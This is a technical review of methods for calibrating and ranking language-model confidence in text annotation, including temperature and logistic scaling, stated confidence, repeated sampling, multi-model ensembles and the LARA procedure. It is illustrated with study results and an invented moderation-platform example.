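Early evidence on language models was encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters and the researchers read the probability of each letter. An annotation prompt with single-token codes has a similar format. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. It worsened when "none of the above"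 replaced one of the options, so probabilities may also be less reliable for label sets that include "other" or "unclear".

Those were mostly pretrained models, which had learned only to predict text. Developers then *post-train* a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which can worsen its calibration. The best-known source for this is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which documented a worse ECE after post-training but did not analyse how the scores had shifted, according to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026). Calibration can also differ greatly between post-trained models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that on medical exam questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were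 right only 55% of the time.

Later work tried to find which part of post-training is responsible. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a third that was also trained on preferences between pairs of answers. The proposed explanation is that imitation training, unlike preference training, penalises a model for inaccurate probabilities. Imitation training can also harm calibration, though. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found visible overconfidence after instruction tuning in several model families, regardless of the tuning data.

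The chat format may also contribute to miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines whether instruction-tuned models are miscalibrated in general or only when they follow that format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), which found that such models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's.

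Kadavath and colleagues also tested models that had gone through preference training. These models looked miscalibrated at first, but rescaling their probabilities with a single temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests, so the original probabilities were still informative.

### Three ways to rescale the probabilities

All three methods learn a correction from examples that people have labelled. The project should test the correction on different labelled examples, because it will usually look more accurate on the examples it was learned from than on new ones.

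*Temperature scaling* divides the model's scores by a single parameter, *T*, like the temperature setting described earlier. With two labels, this divides the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by *T*. The usual choice is the *T* with the lowest *log loss*, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the model's probability for the label the person chose.

A single temperature can't fix every pattern of miscalibration. In the running example, a temperature of 1.36 would lower the top band's 0.995 to the correct value of 0.98, but it would also lower 0.80, which was already correct, to 0.73.

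*Logistic scaling*, also called Platt scaling, has two parameters:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

If the platform applies this to the probability of "1" instead of the top-label probability, *b* can remove a lean towards one label, which temperature scaling cannot do. In the table of comments X and Y, the lean doubled the odds of "1". Setting *a* to 1 and *b* to −ln 2, or −0.69, halves the odds and restores the original probabilities of 0.70 and 0.80. X then comes first in the corrected order.

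*Isotonic regression* assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It fits a step function, merging neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group is less accurate. Suppose four groups of 25 labels, from least to most confident, are right 60%, 76%, 72% and 96% of the time. The method merges the middle two and gives both 74%. It can fit almost any increasing shape, but it needs more labels, and all the comments on one step get the same probability, so they tie in the queue.

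*What is a protest anyway?* (2025), a study of text classification in social science, describes getting calibrated probabilities from language models as an open challenge. It suggests studying how much of a human-label budget should go to logistic scaling.

### Measurements on recent models

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) measured calibration on tasks that resemble annotation, including toxicity detection, sorting user requests by intent and deciding when to call a tool. Each prompt contained a few labelled examples. The table gives the average ECE for randomly chosen examples, before and after temperature scaling fitted on those same examples.

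| Model | Tasks | Raw ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-4-mini | 8 | 0.257 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | 0.209 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 0.122 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 0.102 | 0.073 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On WildGuard, which tests whether a model can recognise harmful prompts, the raw ECE was 0.465 for Phi-4-mini and 0.163 for Qwen3.5-9B. Adding more examples to the prompt generally made the labels more accurate but improved the raw ECE only slightly.

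Rescaling can worsen calibration that is already good. When the task was to spot counterfactual statements in product reviews, temperature scaling raised Qwen3.5-9B's ECE from 0.049 to 0.070. Isotonic regression did poorly with so few labels. In a separate comparison that averaged the three smaller open models, its ECE was 0.111, compared with 0.181 for the raw probabilities and 0.054 for a small neural network that Dhar and colleagues had trained to correct confidence on other tasks. Subtracting the prompt's bias toward certain labels raised Phi-4-mini's average ECE from 0.257 to 0.278, so corrections for label bias, such as the content-free prompt described earlier, need testing too.

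GPT-4.1 was more overconfident in a puzzle task. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied 554 turns in which a person described a puzzle piece and the model chose one of 24, which is similar to classification with 24 labels. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to the token that identified the piece in its action. Confidence averaged 0.97, but only 53% of the choices were right, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.44.

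Poelitz and colleagues fitted a temperature on separate data and obtained 16.5, a very large correction. It lowered the average confidence to 0.53 and the ECE to 0.16. The AUROC was 0.644 before and 0.623 after, a difference well within the noise. The scores therefore became much better calibrated on average but no better at identifying wrong choices. The ranking could change because the interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so the researchers gave missing pieces a fixed low score before rescaling over all 24, and the effect of this varied from turn to turn.

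An AUROC of about 0.64 is weak. Using scores like these to choose examples would find errors somewhat faster than choosing at random, and rescaling the scores would not change that. But the task relied on images and ambiguous descriptions, so GPT-4.1 may do better on ordinary text labels.

Label probabilities are hardest to use for selection when the model reasons before answering. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen3 models reason before labelling prompts as safe or unsafe. Over 64 runs per prompt, between 95% and nearly 100% of the final labels had a probability above 0.99. The researchers then replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that had led to the opposite label. The models switched labels in at least 92% of cases and were again almost certain. This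 directly supports the earlier point that the final probability measures how well the label follows from the reasoning.

One way around this is to read the probability earlier. For two of its datasets, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) stopped the reasoning of Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model at 95% of its length, asked for a one-token answer, and applied temperature scaling. Reading early doesn't help if the answer already appears in the reasoning, because that biases the probabilities that follow, as *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

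Training on the task itself helps more. Yaldiz and colleagues trained the Qwen3 models on 500 labelled moderation examples to output the label directly. On the remaining examples, this reduced the ECE from 0.16–0.24 to 0.04–0.05 and raised accuracy. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels after reasoning gave slightly higher accuracy but left the ECE at 0.11–0.12. The 500 examples would use up the platform's entire budget, and the project would need a model it can train.

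Models that grade other models' answers are also overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) documents this in tests of 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Even ranking examples by confidence may not be reliable on new data. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) points out that earlier methods assume agreement with people rises with confidence, and that this assumption can fail outside the sample used to check it.

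Wang and colleagues used up to 1,000 human-labelled texts per dataset to fit corrections for ratings of qualities such as politeness and hate speech. Logistic scaling cut the ECE to 0.04 or less in every case, but largely by moving all the scores close to the model's average accuracy. It also gave better Brier scores, between 0.13 and 0.22, while most of those after temperature scaling were about 0.25, the score for always predicting 0.5. Wang and colleagues still conclude that temperature scaling is superior because it preserves distinctions between texts, but logistic scaling with a positive slope also keeps the order of the scores. A more likely reason for the narrow range is that the original scores contained little information about which ratings were right.

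### Why a correction from one task may fail on another

A correction describes how one model's scores relate to accuracy on one set of examples. Afrin and Shihab show why that relationship may not hold on another set. Suppose that half of a model's scores are 0.25 and half are 0.75, and that they are exactly calibrated on the original task. On a new task, labels with a score of 0.25 are right 75% of the time and those with a score of 0.75 are right 25% of the time. The calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.5, but the distribution of scores and the overall accuracy of 50% are unchanged, so nobody could detect the change without labels from the new task.

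They also tested how often this matters, using models that judged whether answers were correct on eight tasks ranging from mathematics to summarisation. A logistic correction fitted on one task made the Brier score on another worse than no correction did in 34% of 448 transfers between tasks. Temperature scaling did so in 13%, and fitting the temperature on 16 labels from the new task reduced this to 9%. These rates are for confidences the models stated, and may differ for token probabilities.

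Borrowed corrections were riskier for judges whose raw scores were better. Among four stronger open models, a borrowed logistic correction did harm in 55% of transfers. The borrowed correction also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores worse on average. A logistic correction fitted to 16 labels from the new task improved them and did no harm in any transfer.

A platform that changes its policy, prompt or annotator model should therefore treat the result as a new task and draw a new random sample. It must also reset any cut-off after rescaling the scores. Afrin and Shihab still accepted answers that scored at least 0.5 after applying a logistic correction learned from other tasks. The share accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty per decision, counting both mistakes and answers set aside, rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

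## Token probabilities compared with stated confidence, repeated sampling and ensembles

Rescaling can correct probabilities that are too high, but it helps little when the model gives its wrong labels probabilities as high as its right ones. In that case, or when the preferred model returns no log-probabilities, a project needs another measure of uncertainty. It can ask the model to state its confidence, run the model several times, reword the prompt, add other models, or train a small classifier to predict which labels are wrong.

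*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares several of these signals. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B classified texts from four datasets: two of review sentiment, one of product searches and one of question topics. The table gives averages over the four. The third column is the share of scores that fall on a signal's five most common values, so a high figure means many ties. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

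| Signal | AUROC | Scores on the five most common values | Relative cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability of the label's token | 0.623 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence for the two likeliest labels | 0.689 | 93% | 2.3 |
| Agreement among four runs | 0.573 | 100% | 4.0 |
| Average stated confidence over four runs | 0.678 | 45% | 6.8 |
| Stated confidence weighted by digit probabilities | 0.670 | 1% | 1.7 |

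All six signals beat random scores, which had an AUROC of 0.48, but none ranked the labels well. Signals that took more compute were not reliably better.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence comes from a prompt that asks the model for a label and then for a number from 0 to 100 giving the chance that the label is right. This works with any model, including reasoning models that return no log-probabilities. It requires a longer prompt and a few more output tokens.

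Requests for stated confidence should cover one text at a time. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025) tested two ways of picking tweets for a disaster manager to check. Asking the model for its confidence in each tweet's label separately was more reliable than asking about a whole list of labelled tweets, which gave inconsistent results and sometimes returned the wrong number of tweets. Selecting tweets by confidence worked better than selecting them at random.

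In principle, stated confidence can reveal doubts that the label's probability leaves out, such as missing context or a vague policy. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined the internal activity of a Gemma model just after it had written an answer. That activity explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities explained. Stated confidence therefore contains information that the token probabilities lack, though that information may not be accurate.

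The main practical weakness of stated confidence is that many labels tie. On one of the sentiment datasets, Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values and gave more than half of its labels a confidence of exactly 95. Setting aside the least certain 23.6% of labels would have left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next possible cut-off was 39.7%, so a user who wanted 98% accuracy would have had to set aside that many. The platform in the running example could face the same problem. Suppose its model gives a confidence of 85 or less for 300 comments and 90 for another 2,000 (invented numbers). After judging the 300, the staff would have 200 judgments left for the 2,000 tied comments and could only choose among them at random.

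Merdjanovska and colleagues break the ties with the probabilities of the digits. If the model writes a two-digit number, its weighted confidence is:

Σ 10*d* × P(tens digit = *d*) + Σ *d* × P(units digit = *d*)

Suppose the model writes "95", with probabilities of 0.7 for a tens digit of 9 and 0.3 for 8, and 0.8 for a units digit of 5 and 0.2 for 0. The weighted confidence is 87 + 4 = 91. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true, but the tens digit matters more. With these finer scores, the user in the sentiment example could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the labels. The method needs log-probabilities, so it doesn't work with models that offer only stated confidence.

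Asking a model to rate an existing label is also a weak check. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave open-weight models answers to factual questions and had them write only the probability that each answer was correct. On average, the models gave the correct answer 5.6 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question, but in 22% of pairs they gave the wrong answer more. When a model had originally answered a question wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

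### The dispute over which is better

Much of the case for stated confidence goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), in which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues studied models trained with human feedback. They found that the models' stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities obtained by sampling answers. This fits evidence that preference training can harm the calibration of token probabilities.

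Later work often favors token probabilities over stated confidence. Kim and Kang cite a 2024 comparison by Ni and colleagues, in which token probabilities did better on less common questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models trained by reinforcement learning state their confidence poorly, and that their token probabilities are usually more accurate. This is relevant to current reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning.

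Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure token probability. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts, using five open-weight models on four question-answering datasets. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when measured after the bare question and 0.757 when measured after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it beat token probability after the bare question but lost to it after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, this reversal was too large to attribute to chance.

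Comparisons of calibration were just as unstable. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The average for the bare question was usually below the models' accuracy and the average for the original prompt was always above it, so which prompt gave better calibration depended on how hard the questions were.

Most of these answers were free text. When the models chose from a list of options and replied with a letter, the AUROC comparison moved by only 0.043 on average and the winner never changed. An annotation prompt with single-token codes is similar, so this source of confusion should matter less there. A project can also get both signals from one reply by asking for the code first and the confidence number second, so that the label's probability comes from the prompt that produced the label. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point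 out that a model can be well calibrated on one signal and poorly on the other, so the project should test each separately.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares how much money the two signals save. In one set of tests, a small Qwen3 model answered benchmark questions and human experts took over the uncertain ones, with a cut-off chosen to keep the overall error rate below 5%. The table shows the average saving compared with having experts answer everything.

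| Benchmark | Saving with token score | Saving with stated confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 49% | 38% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 71% | 66% |
| MATH-L5 (harder mathematics) | 63% | 68% |
| Zebra-Logic (logic puzzles) | 44% | 1% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 62% | 30% |

The token score did better than the stated score on four of the five benchmarks. It did worse on MATH-L5, but that result is weak evidence because the savings there had a standard deviation of 15 to 22 points over 100 repetitions. The stated score also required more computation, since it averaged ten replies per question. However, the token score averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in a long answer, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well the probability of a single label would work.

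Farr and colleagues provide closer evidence from their annotation tasks. On their scale, where 50 is about random, numerical stated confidence averaged 55.0 and the gap between the top two log-probabilities averaged 64.2. Nearly all of the difference came from the two open models, Flan UL2 and Llama 3.1 8B, whose stated confidence was close to random at 50.9. With GPT-4o, stated confidence scored 63.3 and the gap scored 65.9.

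These results favour label probability when the prompt asks only for a code, though the advantage is small for stronger models. In the Qwen3-32B comparison, however, stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.661 against 0.623 for token probability. That comparison used the probability of the chosen label's token, and a score that compares the competing labels might have done better, as it did for Farr and colleagues.

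### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling means running the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero. The score is the share of runs that give the most common label.

Repeated sampling wastes money when a model answers with only a label code and returns log-probabilities, because each run is a random draw from a distribution that the log-probabilities already describe exactly. If a comment's label has a probability of 0.78, ten runs can only estimate that figure, with a standard error of 0.13. Repeated sampling is useful when the interface returns no probabilities, or when the model reasons before answering, because the runs can then reach different conclusions.

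A small number of runs gives a coarse score. With two labels, four runs can produce only three scores, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Suppose a model would label a comment "1" in 80% of runs and "0" in the rest. All four runs would give the same label 41% of the time, and the comment would then get the same score as one the model labels identically in every run. With ten runs, that chance falls to 11%.

Ties like these can also distort comparisons between signals. One common measure is the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining labels as the least certain ones are removed step by step. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when no labels remain. If the four runs agree on most texts, a straight line to that endpoint implies that accuracy keeps rising within the unanimous group, even though the score can't rank those texts. For Qwen3-32B, agreement among four runs ranked first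 of five signals when the curve was drawn with straight lines, but last when Merdjanovska and colleagues used steps instead.

### Rewording the prompt

Varying the prompt can reveal uncertainty that repeating the same prompt misses. In *CoAnnotating*, Li and colleagues used seven kinds of prompt to have GPT-3.5 label texts from six datasets. They paraphrased the instruction, moved it after the text, and turned it into true/false, multiple-choice and open questions. One prompt suggested an answer and asked whether the model agreed. They calculated the entropy of the seven labels for each text. For comparison, they used the model's stated confidence and the entropy of seven labels from repeating a single prompt.

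Most texts got the same label every time the same prompt was repeated (zero entropy), so repetition gave little information. Stated confidence was also poor at separating good labels from bad. For news topics, 94.3% of the texts had a stated confidence of 0.8 or more. For sentence pairs that might be paraphrases, labels with higher stated confidence agreed less often with the human labels.

The researchers gave the most uncertain texts to people, the rest to GPT-3.5, and trained a classifier on the combined labels. With 80% of the paraphrase labels from GPT-3.5, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was:

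- 73.1 when they chose by disagreement among different prompts
- 68.6 when they chose by disagreement among runs of one prompt
- 65.8 when they chose at random
- 63.9 when they chose by stated confidence

Using different prompts did not always give the highest score. For question types, when the model provided 60% of the labels, stated confidence scored 86.5 and different prompts scored 80.8. The scores for random choice also rose and fell as the share of machine labels increased, which suggests that gaps of a few points may be noise.

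The study is from 2023, and later models may respond less to changes in wording. Its score was also coarse, because seven yes/no answers can split in only four ways. A project with access to log-probabilities could get a finer score from fewer runs by averaging the label probabilities from two or three wordings. Prompts that suggest an answer are best left out, since they partly measure how readily the model agrees with the user.

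A good ordering of examples does not by itself keep the error rate below a set limit. Zeng and colleagues aimed for an error rate of 5% on three benchmarks. CoAnnotating exceeded it, but their own method, which sets its cut-offs with a statistical guarantee, stayed within it.

### Adding other models

The main reason to pay for a second model is that it may give a different label when the annotator model is wrong with full confidence in every run. The project can combine the two models' scores or send the examples they label differently to people.

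Farr and colleagues combined three models into a joint score. For each text, they took the gap between each model's top two log-probabilities, then added the gaps from models that chose the same label. This ensemble averaged 66.8, compared with 64.2 for the gap from a single model. It worked best on stance, where the least certain fifth of Flan UL2's labels contained about half of the errors. On ideology, however, adding the other models lowered the scores for both Flan UL2 and Llama.

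Running every model on every text costs more than necessary if the cheapest model is usually right. Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024), in *Label with Confidence*, built a *cascade* at Amazon, which consults models in order of price:

1. The cheapest model labels the product.
2. The program finds the band that the model's calibrated confidence falls into.
3. A rule learned from labelled examples either accepts the label for that band or calls the next model.
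4. If the program has called several models, it combines their answers.

They tested it on 12 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a product is a SIM card, with about 14,000 products in all. The table compares each method with the cheapest model on its own.

| Method | Change in F1 score | Relative cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted vote of three models, raw confidence | +2.3% | 7 |
| Weighted vote of three models, calibrated | +4.6% | 7 |
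| Cascade, raw confidence | +1.6% | 1.9 |
| Cascade, calibrated | +5.8% | 3.2 |

Calibration matters in a cascade because the program compares confidence across models, so a score of 0.9 has to mean the same thing for each of them. The best calibrated results used 100 labelled products per task. They also came from the best of several configurations the researchers tried, so a new project should expect smaller gains. The cascade involved no human review, but a project could send people the items on which even the last model has low confidence.

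In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) has two models from different developers each extract names, addresses and consulting hours from scanned French medical directories. The program accepts the fields on which the models agree, and a person decides the rest. A second pair of models and another person repeat the work, and a final reviewer settles any remaining differences. In the finished dataset of 13,595 fields, each pair of models agreed on more than 85% of fields, but agreement was between 75% and 80% before Yi discarded the columns of print on which the models did poorly.

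The method assumes that the two models err independently. Yi multiplies their error rates, 8.7% and 4.4%, to conclude that fewer than 0.4% of fields should be wrong without anyone noticing. To check this, people reviewed 60 randomly chosen fields on which the models had agreed, and found no errors. But that result is compatible with a true error rate of almost 5%, so the check was far too small to confirm the estimate.

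On Yi's own test page, three of the four models read the name "Taibout" as "Taitbout" where it was broken across two lines. The first pair of models agreed on the wrong name, so no person reviewed it. The second pair disagreed, but the person who reviewed their answers also chose the wrong name. The two results matched, so the error passed the final check.

### When models make the same mistakes

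Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

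Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A second model chosen for its accuracy may therefore make many of the same errors as the first.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation may come from surprising events, which would push every forecaster's error in the same direction, so the figure probably overstates how correlated the models' errors would be in text labelling.

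Shared errors are harder to spot in yes/no labels than in free text, because two models that are both wrong about a yes/no question always agree. In free text, two models that both misread a name may write different wrong names, and the disagreement reveals the error.

Suppose the platform adds a second model that is as accurate as its annotator model, so that each mislabels 720 of 10,000 comments. The table shows the results for three invented levels of correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means the two models' errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 means they mislabel exactly the same comments.

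| Error correlation | Comments on which the models disagree | Annotator model's errors among them | Annotator model's errors hidden by agreement |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,336 | 668 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 668 | 334 | 386 |
| 0.8 | 267 | 134 | 586 |

When the two models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. They are equally accurate, so a person who reviews disagreements finds an annotator model error in 50% of them, whatever the correlation, compared with 40% in the platform's least certain band. Higher correlation reduces the number of disagreements, so reviewing them misses more errors. At a correlation of 0.8, the platform would run out of disagreements after 267 comments, with most of the errors still in the pool.

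A less accurate second model lowers the yield, because more of the disagreements are its own mistakes. High agreement can mean that both models are accurate or that they make the same errors. Only checking a random sample of the agreed labels can distinguish these cases, and the sample has to be much larger than 60 items to rule out an error rate of a few percent.

### Learned error predictors

A project with enough human labels can combine several signals instead of choosing one. Bachar and colleagues trained a small ridge regression model to predict whether a language model's content-moderation label was correct. Its inputs included the label probabilities, stated confidence, and two codes the language model could choose instead of "yes" or "no", one for missing evidence and one for cases the policy did not cover.

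They tested nine language models on two datasets, one of 1,680 English texts and one of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Two of the models had no results for the texts. The table gives the AUROC for some of the models.

| Data and model | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy | Learned predictor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text, GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.834 | 0.935 |
| Text, GPT-4o | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.906 |
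| Text, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.817 | 0.814 | 0.822 | 0.876 |
| Video, GPT-4o mini | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Video, GPT-4o | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| Video, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.683 |

Maximum probability, margin and entropy gave almost the same results, so the choice among them hardly matters on a task like this. All three ranked the text labels much better than the scores in the Qwen3-32B comparison did. The predictor helped most where the simple scores were weakest on text, and did little for GPT-4o. On video, it improved the ranking for some models and worsened it for others.

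Bachar and colleagues also assigned dollar costs to errors and reviews. For GPT-4o mini on the text data, they report a cost of $127 without review, $138 when people reviewed labels selected by maximum probability, and $38 when the learned predictor was used instead. For GPT-4o, using maximum probability reduced the reported cost from $127 to $74, and using the predictor reduced it to $51.

These dollar figures make review look cheaper than it was. The test set had 150 errors, so a cost of $127 without review implies about 85 cents per missed error. A review cost about 64% as much, or 54 cents. The predictor sent 148 labels to people, which would cost $80 in reviews alone, more than twice the reported total. The reported total is too low because the published formula charges for every review and every missed error, then subtracts the cost of each error that people catch. Without that subtraction,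 and with error counts worked out from the published F1 scores, the cost is about $120 for the predictor and $210 for maximum probability. At these prices, a review pays for itself only if the label is more than 64% likely to be wrong, so even a good predictor saves little compared with having no review.

The number of errors found per review is a better guide for a project with a fixed budget. The same scores imply that the predictor found about 105 errors in 148 reviews (71%), while maximum probability found about 120 in 339 (35%). Random choice would have found errors in about 17% of reviews.

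For most models, removing the probability features from the predictor raised the reported cost more than removing any other group of features. Removing stated confidence raised it by roughly 5 to 15%, which suggests that stated confidence helps even when log-probabilities are available. These percentages depend on the same cost formula, so their exact size is uncertain. The two extra codes are also useful because a cluster of "policy does not cover this" labels indicates a gap in the policy, which checking individual comments would not fix.

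The main obstacle is the number of human labels needed. The predictor was trained on about 3,500 labelled examples for text and 800 for video, while the platform can pay for only 500 judgments in total. A random sample of 500 would contain about 36 errors. A common rule of thumb is one input for every ten or so errors, which leaves room for about three inputs, such as the margin, the stated confidence and whether a second model agrees. Labelling that sample would use up the budget, so a learned predictor makes more sense for a service that labels new comments every week than for a single collection.

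### Choosing a signal

The signals require different amounts of computation and miss different errors, so a project may do best to use one that needs little computation on every text and a more demanding one on part of the pool. For example, the platform could use label probabilities to choose most of its queries, then run a second model on some of the comments that look safe.

| Signal | Cost | Better choice when | Errors it misses |
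|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | One run | The model answers with a bare code and returns log-probabilities | Misreadings about which the model is certain |
| Stated confidence | One slightly longer run | Log-probabilities are unavailable, or as an addition to them | Errors tied with many correct labels at the same high figure |
| Repeated sampling | Often four to ten runs | The model reasons before it answers | Errors the model repeats in every run |
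| Several prompts | One run per wording | Small changes to the instructions change the labels | Errors that survive every wording |
| Several models | One run per model | Confident errors are costly and a similarly accurate model from another developer is available | Errors the models share |
| Learned error predictor | Hundreds or thousands of human labels | The same labelling task continues for a long time | Kinds of error absent from its training labels |

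## Choosing queries and correcting the probabilities as human labels arrive

The simplest way to use label probabilities is the margin rule, under which people judge the examples with the smallest margins first. On the platform's 10,000 comments, 500 queries cover the whole band from 0.50 to 0.70. Because 40% of the labels there are wrong, these queries correct 200 errors, compared with an expected 36 for 500 comments drawn at random. Correcting the next 200 errors would take 1,000 more judgments, and the 200 after those another 2,500.

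Small projects may struggle to tell whether the rule works. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a study of clinical trial documents, experts reviewed the 40 model decisions with the lowest confidence and confirmed 35 of them. They also confirmed all 24 decisions in a random sample of the rest. If the error rate were the same in both groups, all five errors would still fall among the 40 low-confidence decisions by chance about 9% of the time.

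### When the smallest margins are the wrong queries

Querying the comments with probabilities nearest 0.5 selects the wrong ones if the model is biased towards one label. In the invented example below, the model multiplies the odds of "1" (the comment breaks the policy) by nine. The last column gives the error rate if the platform assigns each group its more likely label.

| Model's probability of "1" | Comments that break the policy | Better label | Error rate of that label |
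|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0.50 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 21% | 0 | 21% |
| 0.90 | 50% | Either | 50% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 1 | 8% |

Human judgments are most useful for comments to which the model gives a probability of 0.90, where judging 100 comments corrects 50 errors. Among 100 comments at 0.50, people find only 10 that break the policy, and the platform could have labelled the other 90 correctly without human help.

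Correcting for the lean also improves labels that nobody checks. At a probability of 0.70, the model's label is "1", which is wrong for 79 in every 100 comments. Switching all of these labels to "0" reduces the errors to 21 in every 100.

Bias like this is common when models judge whether a text is relevant to a search. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with human judges. On one collection with yes/no labels, Gemma-3-4B rated 37.8% of passages too high and 3.7% too low, while Qwen-3-8B rated 20.6% too high and 6.1% too low. *NormasTCU* (2026) found a bias in the same direction on Brazilian Portuguese documents.

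Correcting a systematic bias in the probabilities still cannot separate right labels from wrong ones that have the same confidence. When Yu and colleagues used a four-point scale, Qwen's average confidence on the same collection was 0.977 for passages it correctly called relevant and 0.976 for those it wrongly called relevant.

### How LARA learns the correction

Takehi, Voorhees and Sakai (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, propose a procedure called LARA that learns the correction while people judge. They designed it for test collections, which researchers use to compare search systems. A test collection contains documents, search topics and judgments of which documents are relevant to which topics. LARA works as follows:

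1. The annotator model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a document is relevant. The document's score, *s*, is the label probability of "Yes".
2. LARA uses *s* as its first estimate of the chance that the document is relevant.
3. A person judges the document whose estimate is closest to 0.5.
4. LARA fits a logistic calibrator to all the judgments so far and uses it to update the estimate for every document.
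5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the budget runs out.
6. Each unjudged document gets the label "relevant" if its estimate is at least 0.5, and "not relevant" otherwise.

The margin rule is the same procedure without steps 4 and 6. Humans label the examples with scores nearest 0.5, and the rest keep the model's labels.

A short theorem justifies step 3. Let *p* be the true chance that a document with a given score is relevant. If nobody judges the document, the best available label is wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*). This is 0.1 at *p* = 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at *p* = 0.5. A correct human judgment removes this expected error, so it helps most at *p* = 0.5. The theorem applies to *p*, so querying at *s* = 0.5 is best only if the scores are calibrated there. It also assumes that all errors are equally serious and leaves out the benefit of using the judgment to improve the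 calibrator.

LARA assumes that a document's probability of being relevant never falls as its score *s* rises. The scale of *s* then has a single point below which "not relevant" is the better label and above which "relevant" is. LARA uses no human judgments to explore other parts of the scale.

The comments in the table above illustrate the search for this point. Suppose people judge ten comments with a score of 0.50 and find that only one breaks the policy. A calibrator that only shifts the log-odds would shift them by ln(1/9), or −2.2. This moves the crossing point from 0.50 to 0.90, so the eleventh query comes from there. LARA's calibrator also estimates a slope, so its queries would approach the crossing point less directly.

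The language model runs only once on each document. Running it took about two days for most of the collections. All the refitting for a given budget took 1 to 10 seconds.

### Results for and against LARA

Takehi and colleagues tested LARA on four collections from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC): TREC-7, TREC-8, Robust04 and TREC-COVID. They used the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3.1 as annotators and simulated people's answers with existing human judgments. For each method, they used its mix of human and model labels to rank the search systems that had entered the conference, then compared that ranking with the one from the full human judgments.

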